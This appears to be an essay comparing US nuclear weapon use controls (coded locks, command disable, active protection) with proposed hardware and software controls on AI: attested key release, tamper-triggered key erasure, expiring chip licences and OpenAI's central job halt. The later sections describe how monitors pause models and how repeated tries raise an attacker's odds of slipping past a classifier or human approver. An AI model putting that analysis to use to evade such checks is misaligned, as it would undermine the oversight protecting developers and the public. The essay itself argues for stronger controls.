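The arrangement suggests reasons for the separate code and the handle, though Sandia's report does not give any. The separate code lets a commander give someone the authority to disable a bomb without the authority to arm it. Guards at a storage site may need to disable a bomb at short notice, but they do not need to arm one. If they hold only the disablement code, a guard who turns traitor or reveals the code under threat can cause the United States to lose a bomb but cannot unlock it.

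The selector and handle make it harder to disable the bomb by accident. A technician who sets the right three digits during a drill, or turns the selector to the wrong position, does nothing to the bomb unless someone also pulls the handle. An electrical fault cannot pull it, and a person is unlikely to do so absent-mindedly.

A random guess at the three-digit disabling code has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right. A first guess at the same bomb's PAL, which accepts any of six six-digit codes, has a chance of about 1 in 167,000. The weaker protection for the disabling code seems reasonable, since guessing it would disable the weapon, while guessing an arming code could help someone use it. A short code is also easier to remember and dial while under attack.

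The military's requirements for this system included figures for its reliability and for the chance that it would operate prematurely. An unreliable system could leave a bomb usable after someone has ordered it disabled, and one that operates prematurely would disable a bomb when nobody has ordered it to. Officials removed both figures before releasing the report, so outsiders cannot tell how the designers balanced the two failures. Even with the figures, outsiders might not know how well the system would work in practice, because the report's reliability predictions for the bomb assume that nobody makes an error in handling or preparing it. A crew trying to disable a bomb while attackers break into the site is unlikely to meet that assumption.

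The report does not describe how to repair a disabled bomb either. Field crews maintained these bombs only by replacing parts with a limited life, and the disablement loads sat deep inside the case, so a disabled bomb almost certainly had to go back to a weapons plant.

Stevens defines command disablement as making one or more parts of a weapon inoperable "for a time delay against a specific threat". Sandia's training course describes disablement as irreversible. Both descriptions can be true because they concern different people. The soldiers who own the bomb cannot undo the damage in the field, but a thief with a good workshop, the right skills and enough time might be able to replace the broken parts. Command disable could delay the thief by weeks or months instead of hours, but Stevens's definition does not require the weapon to stay inoperable permanently.

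The current official definition of command disable, in the Department of Defense handbook, is more general than the B61 description. It requires only that a human start the system and that the method be non-violent. The equipment may be inside or outside the weapon. The department notes that not all weapon systems have a command disable system.

### Active protection

Active protection, which not every weapon has, automatically damages or destroys critical components when it senses an attempt to gain unauthorized access to them, according to the same handbook. It is for cases in which the guards are dead or are themselves the thieves.

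The Department of Defense's December 1996 manual was milder. It said active protection systems "may detect" tampering and start actions that disable critical components, and it did not mention physical damage. The change may reflect new hardware or just clearer writing.

Neither definition covers how the system distinguishes a thief from a technician. A sensor can detect that a cover has moved or a barrier has been broken, but not whether the person responsible has permission. Someone therefore has to tell the system before authorized work begins, or confine that work to places where a triggered response would do no lasting harm. It is not publicly known which approach designers took, or how often active protection has ruined a weapon when no one was trying to steal it.

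Outside accounts differ on how severe the damage is. Stein and Feaver wrote that the weapons plant could reassemble the weapon. Also in 1987, Dan Caldwell, another writer on PALs, described a protective skin around the weapon or its lock, and said that penetrating it caused automatic and irreparable damage. He may have meant that whoever broke in could not repair it, in which case the two accounts agree. A design that destroyed only replaceable parts would appeal to the owner, since a false alarm would send the warhead back to the factory instead of destroying it.

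American weapons also contain safety parts called weaklinks, which are easy to mistake for active protection. A weapon needs its weaklinks to detonate, and they fail at fairly low levels of heat or shock. In a fire they fail before the stronglinks do, so the weapon can no longer detonate by the time the barriers around its electrical system fail. Like active protection, weaklinks work without anyone giving a command. But they respond to a crash or a fire, whoever caused it, and designers don't count on them to stop a thief. Sandia kept safety and use control separate, in different hardware and different parts of its organisation, so that a feature meant to stop thieves could not weaken one that prevented accidents.

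### Whether a national laboratory could use a stolen weapon

The boldest claim about these protections is that even a national laboratory could not detonate a stolen weapon without its code. Stein and Feaver wrote in their 1987 history that this was "currently believed", but did not say by whom. Later writers have often repeated the claim, usually with less hedging.

They were also writing about weapons with Category D and F locks and the protective system that came with them, and the claim was never true of the whole arsenal. Taylor thought the Jupiter lock would delay a capable intruder for a few hours, and many weapons in Europe still had mechanical locks in 1981. The claim also covers only detonating the stolen weapon as it stands, not whether a thief could extract the plutonium or uranium and put it into a new bomb, which a national laboratory would know how to do.

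Some evidence supports the belief, and that evidence is better than what most security claims have. Designers at Livermore and Sandia set out to stop people from bypassing the lock, and Sandia paid skilled people, inside and outside the laboratory, to attack the designs for more than two years. The government has kept assessing the protections since then.

Officials have been more cautious in public. Admiral Gerald Miller told a House subcommittee in March 1976 that the purpose of PALs was to reduce the probability of an unauthorized detonation. Twenty years later, the Department of Defense's manual said only that they delay unauthorized people. Neither official source claims that a laboratory would fail to bypass the lock, but neither is quite about the same protections, since Miller spoke before Category F was in wide use and the manual describes active protection separately.

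Testing could not fully establish the claim. A failed attack shows only that a particular team did not succeed in the time it had. The National Security Agency's two weeks with the first PAL were a fair test, yet Kane still found what the agency had missed. To show that no national laboratory could ever succeed, testers would have to rule out methods nobody has thought of yet and account for an adversary who could spend years on a single weapon.

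Tampering with a well-protected weapon would plausibly leave even expert thieves with a broken device that would take a long time to repair. That delay would be a large improvement on the two to four hours of 1962, and it may be all the military needs if it can recover the weapon in the meantime. The stronger claim, that the thieves could never make the weapon work, rests on an unattributed belief from 1987 about locks whose test results remain secret.

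## Why designers wanted weapons that disable themselves and commanders resisted

Commanders objected to the locks, and to any device that could ruin a weapon, mainly because they feared being unable to carry out a genuine order. The designers and the civilian officials who backed them were planning for a case in which somebody had already taken the weapon.

### The designers' case

Without a lock, American control over a bomb on an allied aircraft could depend on the judgment of one young sentry, as Agnew found in 1960. Choosing better sentries would not have solved this problem, because people with access to weapons do not always stay reliable. *Nuclear Weapons Surety* (1989), an annual report to the president by the U.S. Departments of Defense and Energy, recorded 82,736 people in the Defense Department's reliability programme for nuclear duties in 1988. The department permanently removed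 2,294 of them that year, or about 2.8%. All of those removed had passed an earlier check, and almost 17% were removed for drug or alcohol abuse.

Designers also assumed that a capable thief would eventually get past any lock. Officials rate every PAL and coded switch by how long it would hold, according to Bruce Blair, a missile launch officer who became a scholar of nuclear command (*Mad Fiction*, 2014, a review of Eric Schlosser's history *Command and Control*). If troops can't recover the weapon before its lock gives way, ruining its critical parts helps more than a better lock, because the thief then has to rebuild the weapon as well as unlock it.

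Locks could also help commanders by making it less risky to spread weapons out. Weapons in a few well-guarded depots are easy for an enemy to find and destroy. After the United States closed storage sites late in the Cold War, U.S. Department of Defense and U.S. Department of Energy's *Nuclear Weapons Surety*, in its edition covering 1989, noted that having fewer sites reduced exposure to terrorists but raised concern about whether the remaining sites would survive a war. The alternative is to spread weapons among units near the front, where the enemy is more likely to capture them.

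Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist who has researched PALs, argues that this possibility attracted the Pentagon (*The secret code is 00000000*, a 2004 message to a cryptography mailing list). He points out that NATO relied on tactical nuclear weapons to stop an armoured invasion of West Germany, so forward units had to hold them. Those units might be overrun, or a desperate junior officer might fire without permission. A lock reduced both risks. Schlosser writes that Kennedy halted the dispersal of weapons to NATO allies after reading the congressional committee's report on its 1960 tour. If so, commanders in Europe may really have been choosing between locked weapons and fewer weapons.

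### The commanders' case

In Schlosser's account, the military opposed the locks almost unanimously, including all four services, General Lauris Norstad at NATO, and General Thomas Power, who led the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the Air Force's long-range bombers and land-based missiles. The Joint Chiefs of Staff argued that "no single device can be expected to increase both safety and readiness". They thought the weapons in Europe were already safe enough, given what the military needed to do with them. Blair, reviewing Schlosser's book, lists 25 corrections and clarifications but calls it impressively accurate.

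The Chiefs were right about readiness, since a coded lock can't make a weapon fire faster or more reliably. Officers who thought the guards were sufficient therefore saw the locks as a drawback with no benefit. According to Stevens, three high-level committees examined the question in 1961 and the following winter, and some of the studies also favoured no hardware at all.

The commanders' second worry was that the codes might not arrive. According to declassified studies that Schlosser obtained, a small number of Soviet weapons could kill the American leadership and cut its links to the forces. Missiles from submarines off the coast could reach Washington in about six minutes. SAC kept a command post in the air as a backup, but Blair, who served in that unit in the early 1970s, writes that nobody had much confidence it would survive and get the order through.

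Presidents had given some senior officers conditional authority to launch in case an attack cut them off from Washington. Power believed that he could send the order himself if he lost contact with Kennedy. If only Washington held the codes, that authority would be useless after such an attack. But if Power also had the codes, the locks would not restrain him, and Bellovin notes that Power's own colleagues found him worryingly unstable. Wiesner's fallback of releasing the codes to custodians in the field had the same weakness on a smaller scale.

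Power also made the best-known objection to disabling devices. He opposed a mechanism for recalling or destroying missiles after launch, not PALs or anything like the handle on the B61. *Disabling a Nuclear Weapon in Midflight* (Allen and Levin, 2024) quotes his warning, via Schlosser, that such a mechanism would let "knowledge agents" turn the weapon into a "dud". Test missiles usually carried explosives that controllers could set off by radio if a missile strayed. SAC refused to put them on operational missiles, in case the Soviets found a way to destroy the whole force in flight.

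This objection is stronger when one signal can reach many weapons. Someone who wants to disable a B61 has to be at the bomb or in its aircraft, so a traitor with the code could ruin only a few. A radio command could ruin hundreds. Some evidence supports Power's worries about both insiders and radio links. Christopher Cooke, a deputy commander in the Titan II missile force, gave the Soviets information about launch codes and attack options that, according to Blair, applied to the entire nuclear force. In the 1990s a Pentagon investigation found that hackers could take over the main radio site that sent launch orders to Trident submarines in the Atlantic.

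Allen, a retired Marine general, and Levin, a technology executive, think Power's objection no longer holds because of modern cryptography. They propose a one-way encrypted link for aborting a launch, with codes loaded just before the missile leaves. Encryption would make it very hard for an outsider to forge the abort command. It would offer much less protection against an insider who has the key, although loading the codes late would leave a spy little time to pass them on.

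### Why safety and use control have separate switches

Sandia's engineers partly agreed with the Joint Chiefs. They also thought it unwise to make one device serve two purposes, so they used two.

A safety switch and a PAL both normally hold an arming circuit open, but Stevens explains that they need to close at different times. The safety switch should close as late as practical, after the crew has irrevocably committed the weapon to its target, because it no longer protects against an accident once it closes. The PAL should close as soon as practical after authorization arrives, so that the weapon is ready.

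Suppose a crew receives a valid order at 4:00, takes off at 4:15 and releases its bomb at 6:00. If one switch did the work of both the PAL and the safety switch, closing it at 4:00 would leave the bomb without the safety switch's protection in a crash throughout the flight. Closing it at 6:00 would mean the code had to reach the bomb at the last moment, when a failure would be hardest to correct. With separate switches, the crew can unlock the PAL at 4:00 and leave the safety switch open until release.

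Some aircraft did not allow this. The B61-5 was the first weapon with Sandia's improved safety hardware, and some of these bombs stood alert in Europe on ageing F-4 fighter-bombers, which could not send the safety signal in flight. Stevens argued that the loading crew should send it from the ground when they entered the PAL code, which he understood to be as late as practicable. The Air Force instead bypassed the safety switch when it loaded the bombs, so they stood peacetime alert without one of their two main protections against accidental detonation. In 1988 the government was still planning to give all its nuclear-capable tactical aircraft the missing equipment by 2000.

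Designers also pushed to merge the two functions. After a bomber accident scattered plutonium at Palomares, Spain, in 1966, the Livermore laboratory proposed a mechanical safety device for the nuclear part of the weapon. Jack Howard, by then back at Sandia, thought the device would implicitly mix safety requirements with use control. In March 1967 he wrote to Edward Teller, whose committee was advising the Air Force, and urged careful thought before abandoning the policy of keeping the two separate.

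### Which weapons got the features

While the committees were meeting in 1961, the services insisted on changing the device's name from "prescribed action link" to "permissive action link". The new name emphasised that the device allowed use, but the hardware was the same. Some of the resistance was political. Bellovin (2025), in *When your security is too secure*, writes that senior generals considered Kennedy too young and too liberal, and took his order as a sign that he distrusted them.

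Early experience in Europe probably added to commanders' resistance. The batteries and chargers for the first PAL equipment became unreliable, and Sandia sent engineers to work through the problems with the troops. The Joint Chiefs had reason to fear this kind of fault, because even a valid code could not unlock a weapon if the equipment that delivered it had no power.

Progress elsewhere was slow. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (August 1963) put off a decision about PALs for the country's main land-based missile until a feasibility report was ready. In 1989 the department's use control policy covering all the services was still a draft under review, and there was no generally accepted method for evaluating how well use control worked.

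The two surety reports show how uneven the result was. The lock types below come from the edition for 1989, and the command disable information from the edition for 1988.

| Lock on the weapon | Weapons listed with command disable | Other weapons with this lock |
|---|---|---|
| Category F PAL | B61-3 and B61-4 bombs; W84 (ground-launched cruise missile); W85 (Pershing II missile) | None |
| Category D PAL | B61-7 and B83 bombs; W70 (Lance missile); W79 artillery shell; W80-0 and W80-1 (cruise missiles) | B28, B61-2 and B61-5 bombs |
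| Category B PAL | None | B43, B57-2 and B61-0 bombs |
| Category A PAL | None | W50 (Pershing 1a missile) |
| Mechanical combination lock | None | W33 and W48 artillery shells |
| No PAL | None | W56, W62 and W78 (Minuteman); W87 (Peacekeeper missile); W68, W76 and W88 (submarine missiles); W69 (bomber-launched missile); W71 (Spartan antimissile); B53 and B57-1 bombs |

Officials removed passages from both reports before releasing them, so some weapons in the last column may have had command disable. But every weapon listed with command disable also had one of the two most advanced types of PAL. The government was adding disablement to weapons that already had good locks, rather than using it to make up for missing ones.

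A weapon's protection also depended heavily on where it was kept. All weapons stored on foreign soil had at least a combination lock. Warheads on land-based missiles in the United States had no PALs, but the missile systems had coded switches that blocked arming signals. The Departments of Defense and Energy called this "similar protection". Bellovin's distinction between PALs and these switches suggests that the switches were weaker against theft. A PAL is inside the weapon's tamper-resistant barrier, whereas a switch in the missile system can't protect a warhead once someone has removed it from the missile.

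The Navy went without PALs on many of its weapons and relied on physical and procedural controls aboard ship. This is easy to defend for submarines, because a submarine on patrol is hard to steal a warhead from and hard to send a code to. The argument is weaker for surface ships. The W44 anti-submarine rockets had no PALs when the Navy began retiring the last of them in 1989. The surety report for 1988 warned that nuclear-capable ships, and the waterside sites where crews loaded weapons, would "remain at high risk" until security improved.

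Kristensen, a nuclear weapons analyst at the Federation of American Scientists, writes that the W84 had command disable and more safety and security features than any other American warhead. A 1987 treaty eliminated its missile, so the W84 spent most of its life in storage before the government retired it in 2006–2007. Kristensen calls its lock "PAL G", but both official reports list Category F. The official label seems more reliable, unless a later modification changed the lock.

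The 1989 list appears to be the latest public list of its kind. Versions of the B61, B83 and W80 remain in the stockpile, and Elliott's 2005 account still lists them with Category D or F locks. The W76, W78, W87 and W88 also remain, and none had a PAL in 1989. *Right of Launch* (Blair, Philippe and Weiner, 2020) says that missile warheads do have PALs, which personnel unlock before mounting the warheads. Either refits since 1989 added them or the article is mistaken, and public documents don't show which.

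### The eight zeros

*Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark* (Blair, 2004) alleges that SAC fitted coded locks to its Minuteman missiles but set the code to 00000000, which the launch crews all knew. The code supposedly stayed that way from 1962 to 1977. Blair argued, according to the summary in Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014), that the Air Force worried more about delays to a genuine launch than about an unauthorized one.

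When the House Armed Services Committee asked about this, the Air Force replied that such a code "has never been used to enable" a Minuteman. It also said the launch procedure uses codes not stored in the control centers, according to Commonplace Facts (2020), a blog.

Blair (2015) responded by citing the Air Force's own documents. In a technical manual in force in 1973, the eight code dials are normally set to zero, and the wartime checklist has a step for turning a switch beside the dials but none for entering a code. The March 1978 manual adds one. According to SAC's official history for 1977, the change came from a programme called Rivet Save, which removed the enabling code from the launch control centers so that crews would receive it only with a launch order.

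These documents support Blair's main point. If SAC had to remove the code from the launch centers in 1977, the crews did not need anyone to send it to them before then. It is less certain that the missiles themselves received eight zeros. The older manual refers to a "secure code" that became available when the crew turned the switch, so the zeros may have been only a dial setting, with the equipment sending something else. The Air Force's denial would then be literally true but misleading, because it left out the 1977 change.

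The all-zero code did not allow one person to start a war. As HuffPost pointed out, a launch also required verified orders from a safe and two keys turned together, and Blair notes that other crews in the squadron could veto it. But all of these checks depended on the people in the launch centers, unlike a code held elsewhere.

Bellovin thought in 2004 that Blair had confused PALs, which are part of the weapon, with controls on the missile. Kennedy's order dealt with weapons in NATO, where the concerns were capture and allied custody, so Bellovin did not find the zeros surprising. He is right about the order, which did not cover missiles in American silos. He goes too far in saying that PALs had nothing to do with American launch officers, since Wiesner's objectives included preventing unauthorized use by American forces. In 2025 Bellovin wrote that the coded switches on missiles in the United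 States were meant to restrain launch crews. A code that every crew already had could not restrain them. So SAC probably complied with Kennedy's order but made its own safeguard pointless.

SAC eventually accepted a real code because of a plan to save money on staffing. It wanted to employ fewer launch officers, who would work more frequent shifts, and proposed to let one member of each two-person crew sleep on duty. This weakened the rule that two people must watch each other, so SAC needed a technical replacement. Bellovin credits Blair's warnings to Congress, which may have helped, but the official history supports the staffing explanation.

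Crews now change the real codes every year by visiting the launch facilities, a process that can take up to 20 hours, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

### Opening the locks early

Commanders could also tolerate a lock by opening it before they needed the weapon. Blair writes that SAC's bombs had working PALs in storage, but that crews unlocked them when they loaded the bombs onto alert bombers. From then on, the aircraft relied on a coded switch in the cockpit that controlled the bomb bay. The lock inside each bomb therefore protected it against theft from the storage site, but not once it was on an alert bomber.

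A president could face a similar choice today. Blair, Philippe and Weiner describe selective unlock codes that let crews fire only particular missiles at particular targets, and a universal code that releases everything. After ordering a limited strike, a president who expects to lose communications has good reason to send the universal code as well. Crews and command centers could then launch more strikes without the president authorizing them. Restoring control would require physically delivering new codes, which often takes a full day at a missile base and could take days or weeks for submarines at sea.

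Commanders still fear that the code will arrive too late. The usual remedy is to send it early, but this removes the lock's protection during a crisis, when unauthorized use is most dangerous.

### Whether a lock has ever stopped the rightful user

There appears to be no public case of a PAL wrongly locking an American nuclear weapon, or of a disabling device wrongly ruining one. The unreliable batteries of the early 1960s come closest, but Stevens does not report that any weapon stayed locked because of them. An Air Force list for 2009 to 2013 contains nearly 1,500 lesser incidents involving nuclear weapons. Blair says they ranged from mechanical failures to deliberate violations of safety rules, and the mechanical failures could easily include a jammed lock.

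The lack of a known lock failure proves little. The Energy Department classifies information about how someone could deny the United States the use of its weapons, and a report of a failed lock might well reveal such information. Drills can expose some faults, but the military has no reason to publish them. No president has ordered a nuclear attack since the locks were introduced, so no lock has ever had to open for a real attack.

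## The case for tamper responses in AI chips and key stores

People who propose hardware controls on AI have an easier case to make than the weapon designers did, because a tamper response can stop a thief without doing the owner much harm. A bomb that disables itself is useless until a factory repairs it, but a computer that erases an encryption key loses only 32 bytes, and the owner can keep another copy in a vault.

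Proposals for tamper responses in AI chips would keep model weights encrypted everywhere except inside protected hardware. The owner would release the key only to hardware verified to be in a fit state, and the hardware would erase the key or stop working if someone attacked it. Some proposals would also make chips stop unless someone kept renewing their permission to run.

### Releasing the key only to trusted hardware

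Two American research organisations set out versions of this idea in 2024. RAND listed 167 measures for protecting model weights and, according to *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026), recommended decrypting the weights only inside a verified enclave, a part of a processor that other software on the same machine can't read. The Center for a New American Security published *Secure, Governable Chips*, about using mechanisms built into chips to manage national security risks. One of its three writers, Onni Aarne, later co-wrote some of the most detailed proposals for hardware controls, and *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) still cites the report.

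Suppose a company wants to run its model on chips in another firm's data center. With an enclave, the process would go roughly like this:

1. The company encrypts the weights and sends the file. Anyone can copy it, but nobody can use it without the key.
2. The enclave sends back a signed report of the hardware and the software it has loaded. Engineers call this attestation.
3. The company's key server compares the report with a list of approved configurations. If it matches, the server sends the key in a form that only that enclave can read.
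4. The enclave decrypts the weights and runs the model.
5. When the job ends, the enclave erases the key and the readable weights.

The company's control comes from the third step, which does the job of a PAL on a weapon. *Toward Secure AI at the Edge* (2026), which covers AI on devices outside data centers, describes this gatekeeping as the most useful thing an enclave does on those devices. Because secure memory is scarce on small devices, designers usually put only part of the model in the enclave. Any weights that leave the enclave in readable form need some other protection.

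Encryption keeps the weights secret but doesn't ensure that the owner can use them. *Protecting CPU AI On Edge TEEs* (2026) describes a design in which the model's key is derived from another key that only the secure part of the processor can read. A thief who copies the encrypted file learns nothing, but a saboteur can still stop the model from running by tampering with the file on disk. Self-protecting weapons raised the same conflict, though the remedy is easier here because the owner can send the file again.

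*Tessera* (2026) presents a design for feeding encrypted weights to a small device's AI chip at close to full speed. Nobody has yet built it in silicon. It uses one key per model load, and a natural extension would give each layer of the model its own key, so a stolen key would expose only one layer. Commanders got a similar benefit from giving groups of weapons separate codes. The current design would not detect changes to the encrypted weights made by someone with access to the memory. The suggested fix is an integrity check that halts the transfer when the data do not match, which would be a mild and reversible tamper response.

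Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, estimate that constantly encrypting all the data an Nvidia H100 chip exchanges with neighbouring chips over its fast links would take about 3% of its computing capacity, and that encrypting all the data it exchanges with its own memory would take about 11%. Dedicated circuits could reduce both figures, and designers can avoid the need to encrypt memory traffic by putting the memory inside the protected boundary.

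The fullest version of the proposal appears in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), which the British research agency ARIA commissioned. Each AI chip and its memory would be sealed in an enclosure with a second, smaller "guarantee processor" that would monitor all the data and instructions going in and out. This processor could encrypt weights before they left the enclosure, so that only other approved devices could decrypt them, and could block a model from running without its safeguards. The owner might set the rules alone, or a quorum of states might have to agree on them.

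The guarantee processor could only enforce rules about the computation itself. If a user asks a model to look for flaws in software, the chip does the same work whether the user plans to repair the flaws or exploit them.

### What the hardware does when someone attacks it

One way to detect an intruder is to run a fine electrical conductor back and forth through the walls of the enclosure. Cutting the conductor changes its electrical properties. Other sensors can detect lasers, radiation, odd voltages and rapid changes in temperature, and a battery keeps them running if someone cuts the power. Petrie and Aarne explain that the right response to tampering depends on what the owner fears.

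An owner who fears theft of the weights needs the device to erase its keys and any readable data. Computer security engineers have decades of experience with this, which they call zeroization. FIPS 140-3, the US government's standard for cryptographic modules, has four levels, and the highest requires a module to detect physical intrusion and erase its unprotected secrets. In April 2025, four devices on the market, made by IBM and a firm called Private Machines, had the top rating under the FIPS 140 scheme. Nobody had publicly broken any of them, although researchers had broken an older IBM device.

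The owner can recover from zeroization by loading a backup of the key into a sound device, but loading it into one that an intruder has altered is dangerous. Petrie and Aarne therefore suggest that each chip frequently send an "all OK" signal, so that the owner can investigate any chip that stops sending it before using that chip again.

A stolen chip can still run somebody else's model after its keys are erased, so an owner or government that fears misuse of the chip itself needs a tamper response that ruins the chip. One option, which manufacturers could add to existing designs, is a set of capacitors that discharge into critical circuits. Another is to trip thousands or millions of tiny one-time switches, which have to be built into the chip from the start. Like active protection in a weapon, these responses destroy something valuable without waiting for a person to decide.

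In a third approach, the device derives its key from physical quirks of the enclosure, so breaking the enclosure changes them and the key no longer exists. This needs no alarm or battery. However, deriving the key can take seconds, while some attacks require a response within milliseconds, so designers would probably have to combine this approach with active sensors.

Authorized repairs are a problem here, as they are for self-protecting weapons. The chip designers would prefer that nobody open the enclosure after sealing it. That is hard with a large enclosure, because the more chips it holds, the more likely one is to fail. Petrie and Aarne suggest including spare chips and tolerating a few failures. This works best where any chip can take over from any other, and less well in layouts like Google's, where a failed chip disrupts the traffic between its neighbours. They also aim to keep false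 alarms rare, but they do not say how rare.

A current AI chip can give off as much as 1,200 watts of heat, so an enclosure that keeps out probes must still let air or coolant through. The designers also want to keep the burden on AI developers small, and they roughly guess that a tolerable cost increase would be 1–2% in typical cases, or 5% where regulations require the hardware.

Petrie and colleagues keep the tamper sensors entirely separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can set off the response remotely. This deals with much of General Power's worry that one signal might turn a whole missile force into duds, because an attacker would have to attack each sealed chip's enclosure separately.

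But the same design includes a slower way to stop chips remotely. The guarantee processor could, for example, require a signed update every three months and block the chip if none arrived. Whoever signs the updates could stop every chip by declining to sign. People who oppose kill switches in AI hardware worry about this kind of power.

### Permission that runs out

Command disable on the B61 works because someone is standing next to the bomb or sitting in its aircraft. The owner of a stolen chip may not know where it is. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, points out that an "off" signal can't be reliably sent to a chip that is in an unknown place, shielded and offline. His solution is a chip that stops unless it has recently received permission to continue.

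This is known as offline licensing. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) proposed a minimal version that manufacturers could deliver as a firmware update, perhaps within a year, to chips that already had certain security features. The chip would not work without an unused licence from a regulator. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a version in which each licence allows a set amount of computation, after which the chip shuts down or slows down until the operator obtains another. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites a RAND analysis which found that the H100 already counts its own operations, so designers could add a limit set by the licence.

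Firmware is a single target for an attacker, so Petrie's 2025 design spreads the lock across the chip. It has thousands of small "security blocks", each controlling some simple but essential function, such as which way to send a packet of data. Each block works as follows:

1. It generates a random number, which the chip's operator passes to the licensing authority.
2. The authority signs a licence that is valid only for that number, so nobody can use the licence twice.
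3. The block checks the signature and adds to its stored usage allowance.
4. Every operation the block authorizes reduces the allowance by one. At zero, the block stops the circuit it controls.

To use the chip without a licence, an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. Petrie estimates that 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5% of an H100's area. The main design needs no self-destruction and has no secrets to erase, because the blocks hold only a public key.

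The allowance also starts at zero whenever the chip powers on, so a thief who unplugs a licensed chip loses any remaining allowance. The rightful owner also loses it after a power cut, and a data center full of these chips would need new licences before it could restart.

Nuclear commanders would have objected to this arrangement, because a weapon that stopped working when it lost contact with Washington would fail in the situation they most feared, an attack that destroyed Washington. An AI company that loses contact with its licensing authority may lose money, but it has time to restore the connection. Petrie suggests making licences last for days and planning backup ways to deliver them, including satellite links and storage devices carried to the site.

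Losing the signing keys would be the worse failure, because every chip that depended on them would eventually stop working for good. Petrie recommends keeping several encrypted backups in different places. Backups increase the risk of theft, and a thief with the signing keys could license any number of chips, so he also recommends requiring several independent parties to cooperate to use the keys. This resembles split knowledge in PAL recoding, with organisations in place of two soldiers.

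### A halt that leaves everything intact

The closest working counterpart of command disable is probably a software system at OpenAI. OpenAI's *Control Room*, from November 2026, describes a central service that tracks the jobs running models across the company's research computers and can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause the job. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, which followed on 18 November, covers the company's wider precautions, including sandboxes and monitoring.

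凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains how the halt works. Monitoring models check the reasoning and actions of the model in training, and can raise an alarm or pause the job directly if they find a problem. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends the job's identifier to Control Room. The next time the job requests more output from the model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission, and refuses if it does not. The halt can take up to 35 seconds because the system temporarily stores earlier permissions instead of checking afresh each time. OpenAI is trying to make it immediate.

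Thirty-five seconds is much less time than it takes to send troops to recover a bomb, but models can do a lot in that time. A job running 1,000 copies of a model, each producing 100 words a second, could produce 3.5 million words before the halt took full effect. If one of those copies were doing damage on a network, the delay could matter a great deal.

Control Room also fails shut. If it breaks down or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the system refuses all requests from the jobs it covers until the service returns. This makes sense for research, which can usually wait. Control Room covers all of OpenAI's research jobs on its most advanced models, and the company is extending it to others. Customer products have separate arrangements for taking a model out of service.

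The halt leaves the weights and chips intact, and staff can restart the job once they know what happened. It works only on OpenAI's own computers, so it would have no effect on a stolen copy of the model.

### How the nuclear features correspond

| Nuclear feature | Counterpart for AI | What it erases or stops | Whether anyone can undo it | Who resets it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coded lock (PAL) | Key release after attestation | The model cannot run until the key arrives | Yes | Whoever holds the key |
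| Limited-try lockout | Counter of wrong codes in a secure module | The module stops accepting codes, and some modules erase their keys | Usually, but erased keys need a backup | An administrator with separate credentials |
| Command disable | Key revocation | Services stop accepting a key | Yes, with a new key | Whoever issues the keys |
| Command disable | Licence expiry | The chip stops or slows down | Yes, with a new licence | The licensing authority |
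| Command disable | Central halt | A job's output | Yes | The company running the job |
| Active protection | Zeroization | Keys and readable data | Only from a backup | The owner, after checking or replacing the device |
| Active protection | Permanent disablement | The chip | No | Nobody; the owner needs a new chip |

Key revocation means telling every service to refuse a key from now on. If the purchasing manager's signing key leaks, for example, the company can tell its payment service to reject anything signed with it. This works only on services that check for revoked keys. An offline device will keep accepting the old key, which is why chip designers prefer licences that expire.

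Unlike command disable itself, its three counterparts are all reversible. Guards at a storage site would have needed to be nearly certain of an attack before ruining a bomb. An engineer can halt a suspicious job on much weaker evidence, because a mistake wastes only some computing time. Developers can therefore use reversible measures early and often, and reserve destructive ones for when someone has physically broken into the hardware.

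### Where a limit on tries helps

Even a random 128-bit key, half the usual length, needs no limit on tries to protect it from guessing. A limit would only let a saboteur lock out the owner by entering a few wrong keys.

Short codes are different, because people have to remember and type them. A phone's SIM card, for example, normally locks after three wrong PINs, and the owner can unlock it with a longer code from the phone company. Ten wrong entries of the longer code make the card permanently unusable. One device can sensibly have both a temporary lockout and a permanent one that takes effect only after further wrong entries. An AI company could do the same for the codes that administrators use to open a key store.

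A counter cannot limit tries if someone can restore the module's memory to an earlier state and get a fresh set. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes Keyfort, a research project that adds trusted timekeeping and "state continuity" to an open enclave design. State continuity means that an enclave cannot lose its record of what has already happened to it. Offline licensing needs something similar, because a chip that lost its record of used licences would accept them again.

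A delay can sometimes replace a lockout. Petrie sketches a backup security block that uses a long list of secret bits, shared with the licensing authority, instead of cryptography. Every licence reveals 50 of them. After five years of monthly licences, someone who had recorded them all might know half the list, and would have to guess about 25 bits, or roughly 34 million possibilities, to forge the next licence. A circuit that checked a million a second would try them all in about half a minute. A forced delay of one second per attempt would stretch that to about a year, while an honest operator who made a mistake would lose only a second.

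Limits on tries matter most for gates that sometimes make mistakes. An AI system may have a classifier, a program that screens requests and blocks dangerous ones, or a person who approves an agent's riskier actions. Unlike a cryptographic check, these gates let through a small share of what they should stop. If the chance of a mistake on each try is p, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in n tries is

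1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>.

With p at 0.1%, an attacker has about a 0.5% chance of getting through in five tries and about a 63% chance in 1,000. Without a limit, the developer would need a gate that made 200 times fewer mistakes to hold the risk to 0.5% over 1,000 tries. Limiting attackers to five tries is much easier than building a classifier that good.

Real tries are rarely independent. If a classifier always gives the same answer to the same request, repeating a blocked request gains nothing. An attacker who learns from each refusal does better than the formula predicts. Human approvers also make more errors as they tire. If an approver's error rate doubles from 0.1% to 0.2% halfway through 1,000 requests, the attacker's chance of at least one success rises from 63% to about 78%.

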